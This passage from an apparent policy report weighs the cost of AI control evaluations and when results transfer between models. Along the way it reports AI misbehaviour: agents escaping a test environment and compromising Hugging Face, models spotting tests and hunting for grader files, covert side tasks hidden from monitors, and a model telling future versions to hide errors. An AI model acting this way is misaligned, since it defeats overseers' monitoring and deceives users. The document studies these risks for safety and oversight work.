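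A random sample can detect a widespread problem. If staff would fail 10% of audits, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90). If they would fail only 5%, the same chance requires 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the developer's staff. The estimate excludes the auditors' initial training and the work of giving them access.

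That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, compared with ten minutes for a flagged action, but the whole pilot would take little more time than one day of human review in the example. The audits could show that nobody at the company understands how the monitor decides which thefts to report, though they wouldn't catch an individual theft of the customer database. The approach still needs a trial at a frontier developer, and its grading rules are untested. The auditors would also have to return when the monitor is replaced, because staff who understood last year's monitor may not understand the new one.

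## When test results for one model can stand for another

A company could avoid much of this repeated work by showing that its old results still hold for its new model. Suppose the company with the coding agent has paid for 3,000 clean runs with the old model. It would rather spend a few thousand dollars comparing the new model with the old one than another $96,000 on a full test. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the models differ and where the company will use the new one.

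### Ability, inclination and setting

An old result can stand for a new model if three things are true:

- Ability: the new model is no better at getting past the safeguards.
- Inclination: it is no more likely to try.
- Setting: it works somewhere no more dangerous, with no wider permissions, no slower response to alarms and nothing more valuable within reach.

If the conditions on ability, setting and inclination all hold, the new model is no more likely than the old one to carry out a successful attack, and a successful attack would do no more damage. The results of a control evaluation on its own carry over if just the ability and setting conditions hold, because testers already assume that the model will attempt an attack. The inclination condition matters when the developer also relied on the old model rarely misbehaving, as most developers do.

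Testing the new model's ability directly saves nothing, because if the old model failed in all of its 3,000 attempts, the company needs another 3,000 runs without a success to show the same for the new one. It is cheaper to compare the models on something the old one often managed, such as getting past a deliberately weakened monitor. If the old model did this in 50 of 100 attempts, 100 attempts by the new model would cost $3,200 at $32 a run, and would be enough to estimate the difference between their success rates to within about 14 percentage points.

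If the new model succeeded 75 times, the company would know it had to pay for the full test. If it succeeded 48 times, the company would have some reason to think the model's ability hadn't grown much. But the company would be partly guessing if it used results against a weak monitor to predict results against the real one. The new model could be no better at the common tricks but much better at one rare trick that beats the real monitor.

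Evidence about a model's inclination to misbehave comes from automated audits, checks of its training data and records of ordinary use. These cost much less than running 3,000 attacks, but a scheming model has a reason to behave well in them.

The setting is the cheapest of the three to check, since the company can compare the old and new lists of permissions, tools and staff without running the model. The AI Security Institute has suggested retesting after changes such as new tools, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for a particular field, or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also suggests retesting after advances made elsewhere, because outside research may let users get more out of an old model and so make its results out of date, even if the developer has changed nothing.

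### From a new checkpoint to a rival's model

Test results are easiest to reuse for a later checkpoint of the same model after a little more training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly change how a model behaves, so nearly every new model needs a new audit. It exempts very small "patch" runs that use less than 5% of the compute used to fine-tune an already evaluated model, provided there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours that matter. On a strict reading, the exemption doesn't cover a second patch on top of an unevaluated first one.

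The 5% limit is convenient because computing is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that poisoned training data or other deliberate sabotage could substantially change a model's alignment even when its abilities and the usual training methods stay the same.

Results for a finished model also don't cover the checkpoints that came before it. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. If a company lets an unfinished coding agent work on its servers in March, testing the finished version in June is too late to protect the customer database from the earlier one.

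A developer can also put the same model behind different safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and assessed both in a single system card. The card reports how well Mythos 5 resists attacks on AI agents and applies the result "by extension" to Fable 5. This makes sense for facts about the model itself, but not for a control evaluation, which measures how the model and the safeguards perform together.

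An exception is a new set of safeguards that keeps all the old ones and adds more. The old failure rate should still be an upper bound, as long as the additions don't interfere with the old safeguards. For example, a second monitor that tripled the number of alarms could raise the failure rate, because reviewers would have less time for each alarm.

It is harder to apply a model's test results to its fine-tuned versions, because training a model to change one behaviour can change others. Anthropic makes variants of its models that refuse fewer requests, for use in safety tests. It assessed the Claude Opus 4.6 variant with automated audits alone and found modest increases in measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, though the scores stayed within the very low range of its recent models. The variant was also significantly more willing to go along with instructions saying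 that it had already copied its own weights out of the company.

Anthropic also audited Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fine-tuned for classified government work. Claude Gov cooperated with apparent misuse much more often than the ordinary model, in some cases more than its developers had intended, but its scores for deception and sabotage barely changed. In both cases a short audit found unplanned changes. This is encouraging for low-cost comparisons, but it doesn't show how many changes the audits missed.

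Most fine-tuned models get less attention than this. Anthropic lists the alignment of its other fine-tuned models, including those that customers fine-tune themselves, as "Not evaluated". It notes that these models have limited use and that the most capable of them start from Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. This argument relies on the models having low ability and being used in modest settings, and a customer who gave one wide permissions would undermine the assumption about settings.

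Suppose two companies run identical open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. The second company can confirm within minutes that its copy is exact by comparing a checksum, a short code computed from the file. Tests of what the bare model can do then carry over completely, but everything around the model may differ, including its instructions, tools, monitor and on-call staff. The second company can therefore skip some capability tests but still has to test its own safeguards. If it compresses the weights to save money or fine-tunes them, the checksum no longer matches, and even the capability results are in doubt.

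Anthropic says it is far less able to monitor its models at other organisations than at its own. A government office that uses Claude therefore can't count on the safeguards Anthropic describes for its own staff.

The next generation of a model has different weights but shares some of its predecessor's history. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability, and that people had used Opus 4.5 very widely without seeing signs of dangerous hidden goals. In one measurement that supports the comparison, the models had to answer mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning, and both solved about half of those that take a person 3.3 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning should therefore miss about as much with either model.

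But in a different test, when models were told to complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 did so significantly better than earlier models. This ability is close to what a control evaluation measures, and it changed between two models that Anthropic considered very similar. Anthropic found the result concerning but didn't think the ability was strong enough to undermine its other conclusions.

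Some model generations differ much more than others. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview separately in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*. The report used experience with earlier models as background, but newly examined how well this model could keep secrets and reason without showing it. According to thezvi, an internal model that Anthropic described in August was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it was not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A developer can't tell from a version number how much a new model differs from the last one.

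A single change between models can make an old result inapplicable. Astra can do more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 can. If OpenAI had shown that a reasoning monitor caught 99% of attacks by GPT-5.6, that figure couldn't stand for Astra, even if Astra were no more inclined to attack.

Test results are hardest to apply to another developer's model, even if its benchmark scores are the same. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that much of Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4.6 rests on continuity with earlier models, and that no such continuity exists between competing firms' models. Two models can each solve 70% of a set of coding problems after different training, and one may be far better at hiding what it does. The second developer also has no record of the other company's model running on its own servers.

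### Equal scores and evaluation awareness

Equal scores on a test of misbehaviour don't show that two models behave equally well. One may be better at recognising the test, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model could act differently once people are using it.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described a rise in evaluation awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation would, that recognising a test helped cause the good behaviour.

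A simple model shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of the situations it takes to be real, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The rate that testers observe is

q × (1 − r).

Now suppose three models each misbehave in 2% of tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Observed misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in real use |
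|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 20.6% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 20% |

At the awareness rates Hobbhahn gave, the distortion is small. It becomes serious when models recognise most tests. This is plausible for the newest models, because most audits were still easy to distinguish from real use in the realism experiments described earlier. A model could also save its worst behaviour for real opportunities, in which case no correction of this kind would be enough.

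Developers can't simply measure r and adjust the score, because they mostly count the cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic's lower-refusal variant of Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often than the ordinary model, but Anthropic believes both recognise tests about equally often. The ordinary model tends to mention testing when it refuses something, so a model that refuses less also mentions testing less.

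Comparisons within one family of models are more trustworthy if the old and new models recognise tests at about the same rate, because their scores then have similar errors and the difference between the scores is still informative. Evaluators can't assume that two models from different developers recognise tests at similar rates.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's reviews

Anthropic's February report covered the company as a whole, and Anthropic planned to publish a new one every three to six months. To assess the risk of sabotage, it examined Opus 4.6 in detail and argued that its other models posed similar or less risk. It said that most of them either had done about as well in audits and had similar or lighter uses, were much less capable, or had far fewer opportunities to do harm.

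The report also lists changes that would cast doubt on its argument about sabotage, some of which appear below. SHADE-Arena is a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task alongside its ordinary work without a monitor noticing.

| What the argument relies on | A change that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Audits still work on the model | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
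| Safeguards can contain the model | It scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena |
| Progress is gradual | It has at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains equivalent to five times the computing in its initial training |
| People can see what it does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour in a setting where sabotage is possible |
| People take part in safety work | No expert regularly reviews the work in some critical safety or security function |

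A developer can check several of these with almost no extra work, since it already knows how much it trained a model and how many staff monitor it. If a new model starts from the same base as Opus 4.6 and goes through similar fine-tuning on a similar scale, Anthropic thinks a light audit might be enough, made up of automated audits, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena.

The thresholds are matters of judgement, and Anthropic says that no single test would settle whether a model had become dramatically better at causing subtle harm. A model that scored 59% wouldn't be clearly safer than one that scored 61%. Still, a published list lets outsiders see when the developer should test again, and a developer that ignored its own list would have to explain why.

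Anthropic also reused old material to test its monitor. At the time, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.5, which checked samples of the code and commands produced by Anthropic's coding agents, including Opus 4.6. One set of test attacks came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had generated them with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The monitor caught all 37, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 8% for similar attacks, at 95% confidence.

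Attacks by Opus 4.6 might be harder to catch, because it was much better than earlier models at hiding side tasks. Anthropic also had more realistic examples, but only five, which staff made by editing records of real work. The monitor caught all five, but a monitor that missed 45% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20. Anthropic, which called the exercise an early pilot, avoided the work of producing attacks with the new model but didn't learn how well the monitor would catch them.

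METR reviewed a different part of the report, about the danger of AI automating research and development. According to METR's summary, Anthropic claimed there that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" was very low. Extending the claim to weaker models is sound, because a weaker model can't automate research that a stronger one can't. An argument that a model isn't inclined to misbehave couldn't be extended in the same way, because a weaker model may be more likely to misbehave.

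METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. In Anthropic's staff survey about replacing entry-level researchers, the lowest probability available was "<50%". Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR thought such follow-ups could push people towards answers that implied less risk.

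METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR (2026) reasoned similarly about Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the same model, writing that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

A record of public use takes evaluators almost no work to produce, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it doesn't exist for a model that stays inside the company. It also can't rule out that a model is deliberately behaving well for many months before misbehaving. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for today's models because it would have expected to see clumsier failures first. It also says that its argument from past experience can't show in advance that all future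 models will be safe.

METR's review took nine weeks, from March 6 to the publication of its findings on May 8. By then Anthropic had been using a more capable model, Mythos Preview, for at least a month, and METR stated that its review didn't apply to that model. In August Anthropic raised its February estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

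### Assessing the company at intervals

If a review of one model can go out of date before the review is published, evaluators might do better to assess its developer at regular intervals. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and described the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts to disclose, and then published a report on all four on May 19. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

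METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to ability, inclination and setting. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

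One assessment like this can cover every model a company uses during the period, including models it never releases, but the results soon go out of date. METR expected the agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

The report is also of limited use to a developer that wants to adopt another's safeguards. A fifth company could learn what kind of evidence to collect, but not whether Google's monitoring would work on the fifth company's agents. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the participating companies, and let them remove or anonymise confidential details. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR gave the companies these options partly because it depends on good relations with them.

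Longer intervals between assessments save work but leave changes unexamined for longer. If important changes happen at random times, the average wait for the next assessment is half the interval, which is 26 weeks with yearly assessments and six and a half weeks with quarterly ones. The company with the coding agent releases a model about every two months, so with yearly assessments it would often have replaced the model three times before anyone examined the change.

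### Continuous assessment

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside the developer continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and carry out targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They accept periodic reviews only as a temporary arrangement where continuous assessment isn't yet possible. Apollo Research also argues that embedded evaluators need lasting, deep access to check a safety case about scheming.

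The main saving from keeping evaluators on between releases is that they don't have to start again each time. They already know the systems and have contracts and computer accounts. They can also see when a manager gives an agent new permissions or a team switches off a monitor, so they can choose which old results to discard. An outside team that arrives a week before release has to find out about these changes first or retest everything.

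Under continuous assessment, the company also has to pay evaluators between releases. A team of six would work 312 person-weeks a year, six times the 52 person-weeks in the earlier example of two red-teamers testing six releases. At METR's top salary, the team would cost about $3 million a year. A single permanent evaluator would cost the same as the six separate tests, but would have to cover the whole company alone.

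Charnock and colleagues also note that assessments take up the developer's staff time, which may slow or displace other work. They suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce this burden. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators could use their research on scheming across several developers, but only if assessing training runs becomes normal practice.

The company still needs to test its safeguards by attacking them with the new model. But an evaluator who has worked at the company's offices for a year can tell it sooner that it needs this test, and may save it from repeating other tests.

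### What the rules require developers to repeat

Charnock and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code makes allowances for a model that its developer can show is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Equal benchmark scores aren't enough to show this. The developer must also know of no difference, such as in the model's inclinations or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk. This comes close to requiring that ability, inclination and setting be no worse, although a developer that hasn't looked for differences may not know of any.

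An Illinois law, SB 315, instead requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Because the audits are annual, a developer with twelve releases a year pays for as many audits as one with two.

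An annual audit of this kind isn't a control evaluation. If the coding company's framework let it reuse old results after a light comparison, an auditor could find that the company had followed its framework even though nobody had tested the safeguards against the current model.

Developers can also set their own triggers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mentions a commitment that applies to all future frontier models "exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". A trigger like this is easy to understand and targets the models most able to do harm, but it would miss a model that was no more capable than Opus 4.5 but more likely to misbehave. It would also miss changes in the context in which people use a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on that context.

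### The missing measurement

Medicine has a well-established way to let one product rely on another's tests. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually doesn't repeat the large trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. Instead, it gives both versions to a small group of volunteers and measures how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood, and how quickly. If the generic's results fall within limits set in advance, typically 80% to 125% of the original's values, regulators let the earlier trials count for the generic.

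This works because the two products contain the same active ingredient, and researchers have good reason to think that equal amounts of it in the blood will have equal effects. It also works because a drug can't detect that it is in a trial and act differently as a result.

A matching checksum can confirm that two copies of a model have the same weights, but it doesn't cover the setting in which each copy is used. No one has a comparable measurement for two different models. A SHADE-Arena score is perhaps the closest, because it measures how well a model can hide harmful work from a monitor. But no one has shown that two models with equal scores will get past a real company's safeguards equally often.

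To find out, researchers could run full control evaluations on a range of models and see how well the cheap score predicted the results. With 20 models and 3,000 coding runs for each, the computing would cost about $1.9 million at the earlier price. They would have to use safeguards weak enough to fail fairly often, because if all 20 models had zero failures, there would be no differences for the score to predict. If the score predicted the failures, other developers could use the finding without repeating the study, at least until they had a model very different from those 20.

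## How far one project's success lowers the costs of others

A developer that has brought its own agents under control can't simply pass its test results on to others until someone finds a cheap measurement that predicts how a new model will fare against old safeguards. It could still publish its software, lend its staff or sell access to its model, each of which would reduce a different part of another developer's costs.

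### The idea of a careful leader

Holden Karnofsky, in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), asked what a company should do when it is close to building very powerful, possibly dangerous AI. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but waiting may let a less careful company cause one. Karnofsky hoped that careful developers would together be strong enough to contain the careless ones. They could publish safety techniques for everyone, share more sensitive findings with selected developers, and make deals in which each project uses its AI systems to watch the others for signs of danger.

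Karnofsky's more detailed *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* follows an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to build transformative AI within a year. Magma produces safety research that others can use and seeks deals with competitors to reduce the pressure to race, possibly including mergers or letting other labs own part of Magma. A neutral international body spreads the useful results and tracks dangerous projects. Magma can't publish everything, because information about avoiding misaligned AI often overlaps with information about building powerful AI.

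An alignment tax is the extra money or time, or the lost performance, that a developer accepts to make its AI safe. A leader that finds more efficient safety methods lowers this tax for everyone, so more developers should be willing to accept it, though some may refuse even a low one. Karnofsky imagined that safety took only about 10% more effort and still found the situation worrying, because so many developers would have to make that effort. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of making it, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

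Karnofsky also didn't expect alignment to be a one-time effort. He dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem because he expects systems with different capabilities to pose different problems. Even if Magma succeeded with one model, both Magma and other developers would therefore still have work to do on the next.

*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends the Magma scenario, and its two authors disagree about how much a careful leader could achieve. One gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. The more pessimistic author thought a twofold change in efforts to reduce AI risk would shift the risk by about 3% of its current level, so doubling the effort would lower a 75% risk to about 73%. The other expected a shift of only 0.4%. These are personal guesses about an imaginary company, but if they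 are right, cheaper safety work would make little difference by itself.

*Alignment is not all you need* also warns that other developers may implement a good solution badly, and that a responsible developer that slows down for safety may fall behind less careful ones.

Karnofsky became more hopeful about partial success. Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview with him includes the argument that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past, so safety measures could be worth having even if only some companies adopt them. Several responsible companies could also use their AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones.

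Whether it is enough for only some companies to adopt good safeguards depends on the kind of harm. If nine companies have them and a tenth doesn't, an agent can still steal the tenth company's customer database. But if the agent then copies itself onto servers around the world, the other nine may be able to help find it and shut it down.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could accept that a careful leader would be useful and still doubt that it would save other developers much money. The argument has five steps:

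1. Other developers can copy a control method cheaply.
2. Evidence that the method works on one model doesn't carry over to a different model.
3. New evidence is expensive.
4. Nobody else can bear that expense for them.
5. So most of the cost falls on each developer again.

The sceptic's first step may overstate how easily others can copy the leader. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies need enough detail about each other's work to replicate it on their own systems and learn whether it works there. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' papers and risk reports to see how they handle monitoring or alignment training, and she says these documents generally lack the practical detail that would make them more helpful. If the company with the coding agent reads that a rival's monitor gives extra attention to risky commands,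 its engineers still have to work out which commands those are. The leader could fix this by publishing more, but until it does, its success helps others even less than the sceptic assumes.

The best objection to the second step is that some safeguards depend much less on the model than others do. A monitor may catch one agent and miss a more skilful one, but a server with no connection to the outside world should stop any agent from sending out the customer database. A developer that relied on isolation could therefore reuse more of another developer's evidence.

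However, most coding agents need some outside connection, and isolation can fail against a better model. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment before they compromised Hugging Face. Anka Reuel, a Stanford PhD candidate who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that testing a whole system instead of a model, and then several agents together, adds many sources of variation to the results. A developer that copies a complete control system has to account for all of them.

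Evidence also looks fairly cheap at some of the prices given earlier. Computing for 3,000 coding runs cost $96,000 and six person-weeks of skilled labour cost $58,000, a total of $154,000. With six releases a year, that comes to $924,000, a negligible expense for a large AI company.

But this buys only a modest evaluation. To show that the safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts instead of 1 in 1,000, the company would need about ten times as many runs. The computing for six models would then cost $5.8 million, not including the monitor or runs with an honest agent. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to test on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, not counting the considerable engineering work of setting up and maintaining the tests. A thorough evaluation is therefore expensive,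 at least for a small developer.

Outsiders can pay for some of the computing and labour, so the claim that nobody else can bear the expense is the weakest part of the argument. Donors pay METR's staff, and AI companies have given it free computing. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluators but is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

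They can't take over everything, though. The developer's own engineers have to explain its systems, set up access and fix any problems the evaluators find, and the developer has to wait for the results. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published in November 2026, reports that the companies that develop the models still do much of the testing themselves. So each developer currently bears much of the expense, even if it doesn't have to.

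The word "most" in the sceptic's conclusion also needs numbers to support it. In the earlier invented example, free design work saved the developer 54% of its total costs in the first year and 31% over three years. A leader could have saved that developer more than half of its costs in the first year, even with no outside money, but the conclusion becomes more accurate with each new model.

### When there is no finished evaluation to export

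The argument so far assumes the leader has an evaluation worth copying. Cotra, who worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts anyone has one for the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that researchers haven't settled on a way to measure whether more capable AI would work against the people meant to control it. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just better at those tests.

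UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. According to Business Standard, a November 2026 Anthropic paper argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations.

Cotra's objection applies less strongly to control evaluations than to tests of a model's inclinations. A control evaluation assumes that the agent will try to steal the database, so testers don't need to measure how likely that is. Anyone can also check whether the data left the server. But testers still have to elicit the model's best attempt and think of the attacks that matter, and they have no settled way to know when they have done either.

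Cheap copying could even do harm if the methods are immature. If ten developers adopt the same evaluation and it misses one way of stealing data, all ten may have the same gap in their safeguards and the same reassuring results. If some of them had designed their own tests, one might have found the gap and warned the others.

Cotra proposes publishing much more evidence. She thinks the current focus on verifying companies' claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and show their evidence so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. Publishing evidence would help competitors learn from each other, since private exchanges between them are socially and legally difficult. Cotra says people have tried a private programme for sharing evidence between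 labs and found it very difficult.

Publishing evidence takes more work than publishing a conclusion, because someone has to explain the methods and negotiate redactions. Cotra calls openness the "north star" for METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, but even that report described its methods without including the prompts and code. A second investigator could assess the findings but would have to rebuild some of the tools.

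### What a successful project could offer

A leader that wanted to help could do more than publish. The table compares five kinds of help using the earlier cost categories: design, integration, evaluation of each model, and human review in daily use.

| Kind of help | Costs it could reduce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, tools and test sets | Design | Missing details, and models that learn the tests |
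| The leader's own red-teamers | Labour in each evaluation | Trade secrets and a shortage of people |
| Evaluation as a service | Design, and some labour in each evaluation | Secrets on both sides |
| The leader's AI as red-teamer and reviewer | Labour in each evaluation, and human review | Trust in the leader's AI |
| Access to the leader's controlled model | Design, and much of the evaluation of each model | Dependence on a competitor |

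Nothing in the table removes the cost of integration. Even a company that buys access to somebody else's model has to decide which servers the model can reach and who responds to alarms.

Lending red-teamers would help with one of the scarcest resources. People who built a control method could quickly notice that another developer had set it up incorrectly. But if five developers each needed the 52 person-weeks a year from the earlier example, the leader would have to give up five people full-time.

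The recipient might also refuse to let them in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies already worry that independent evaluators working inside them will carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A competitor's employees would surely face more suspicion.

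A company's staff may also hesitate to cooperate with outsiders. TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could discourage others from sharing.

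Restrictions on access also take up evaluators' time. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

An independent organisation that offers evaluation as a service has fewer conflicts of interest than a competitor. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a cheap version of this service, in which the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests. The developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. The evaluator can sell the same tests to many developers, and each developer pays for its own computing. But a fixed set is less useful than direct access because an evaluator who sees something odd in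 a transcript can't immediately try a new test.

Confidentiality is a problem for both parties. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers, such as test sets. If the coding company runs the evaluator's tests itself, its staff can read them, and the tests could end up in the next model's training data. If the evaluator keeps the tests and asks for access to the model, the company has to worry about what the evaluator might learn.

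Apollo thinks developers can contain some secrets better than others. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can let outsiders analyse it on its own computers and limit how much data leaves. But an algorithmic trick may fit in a sentence, so once evaluators have heard it, only a confidentiality agreement stops them from repeating it. Still, Apollo notes that financial auditors, chip factories and security companies routinely handle their clients' secrets. This suggests that confidentiality makes sharing evaluators slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

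Checking the developer's own tests is a cheaper kind of service. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) calls this a confirmatory assessment. The assessors examine how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, whereas in a robustness assessment they apply their own methods. Confirmation saves the assessors work and makes the results more credible, but it saves the developer very little, because the developer still has to run the tests.

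### Help from another developer's AI

AI systems could handle far more work than a few visiting red-teamers. The automated researchers described earlier cost about $4 an hour each to run, and an AI reviewer can read transcripts at any hour. If a leading developer had an AI system it could trust, it might let other developers use that system to attack their safeguards and respond to their alarms. This would reduce E and A, the two costs that publishing a method barely reduces.

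The recipient would have to trust the leader's AI with its transcripts, its code and the weaknesses in its safeguards, and also trust the AI's judgement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer that did this could spoil a control evaluation without attacking anything itself.

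The leader's control evaluation might show only that the AI can't steal the leader's data from behind the leader's safeguards. At another company, the same AI would work behind different safeguards and do a different job, in which the easiest way to cause harm might be to call a dangerous action harmless. That company would have to test the AI with planted attacks and have people check its verdicts. It could save a lot on reading transcripts, but the tests and checks would be a new cost.

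Renting the controlled model could save more. If the coding company rents the leader's model instead of building its own, the leader can evaluate that model once and run part of the monitoring for every customer. This fits Karnofsky's hope that safe systems will become widely used, which would give careful developers more resources and a lasting advantage.

But a customer can still give a well-tested model dangerous permissions. And Karnofsky worries most about developers that want to build their own powerful AI, for profit or influence. They would gain little from renting a competitor's model, and might fear that the competitor would raise the price or end their access. Renting therefore does much more for companies that only want to use AI than for the leader's rivals.

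### When partial help makes things worse

Help that makes an AI system safer can also encourage its developer to deploy it too soon. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. A system can become safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still be too dangerous for society, because other people would bear part of the harm.

Suppose the coding agent would bring the company $5 million a year. A theft of the customer database would cause $500 million in damage, but the company would pay only $50 million of it and its customers would bear the rest. Without safeguards, the chance of a theft is 20% a year. The company's own expected loss is $10 million a year, so it doesn't use the agent.

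Now a leader gives the company a free monitor that cuts the chance to 2% a year. The company's expected loss falls to $1 million, so it goes ahead, but the total expected damage is still $10 million, twice the agent's value. The dangerous valley in this example covers every risk between 1% and 10% a year, so the monitor has moved the company into it despite working well.

Karnofsky had a related worry that making AI safe enough to sell could take much less effort than making it robustly safe. Leaders still have a reason to share their methods, since many companies would use their agents anyway and would be safer with the monitor. A leader could publish the tests together with the monitor and say clearly what risk remains. Making companies pay for more of the damage would also remove their reason to deploy too early.

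### Who can afford an evaluation

Suppose a thorough programme of evaluations costs $10 million a year, slightly more than the $9 million for six models in the earlier example. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, but half the total budget of a developer with $20 million to spend.

Price alone is no reason for the top AI companies to skip an evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put these companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so a $10 million fee would be about 0.05% of the lowest figure and 0.01% of the highest. They note that fees of $10 million to $50 million would be similar to what large US companies in the S&P 500 pay on average for financial audits. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in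 AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

A developer with $20 million couldn't train a frontier model, which Hugging Face estimates would cost $50 million to $100 million. It would probably fine-tune an open model or rent a closed one. If its model is too weak to do serious harm, capability tests are enough, and they cost much less. But if somebody publishes the weights of a powerful model, the small developer can get a dangerous agent for almost nothing and still has to pay the full price of showing that its safeguards can contain it. Financial help would make the biggest difference in that case.

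### Pooling the money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, an independent nonprofit would run it, and donors could add to it. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent administrator would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors working together.

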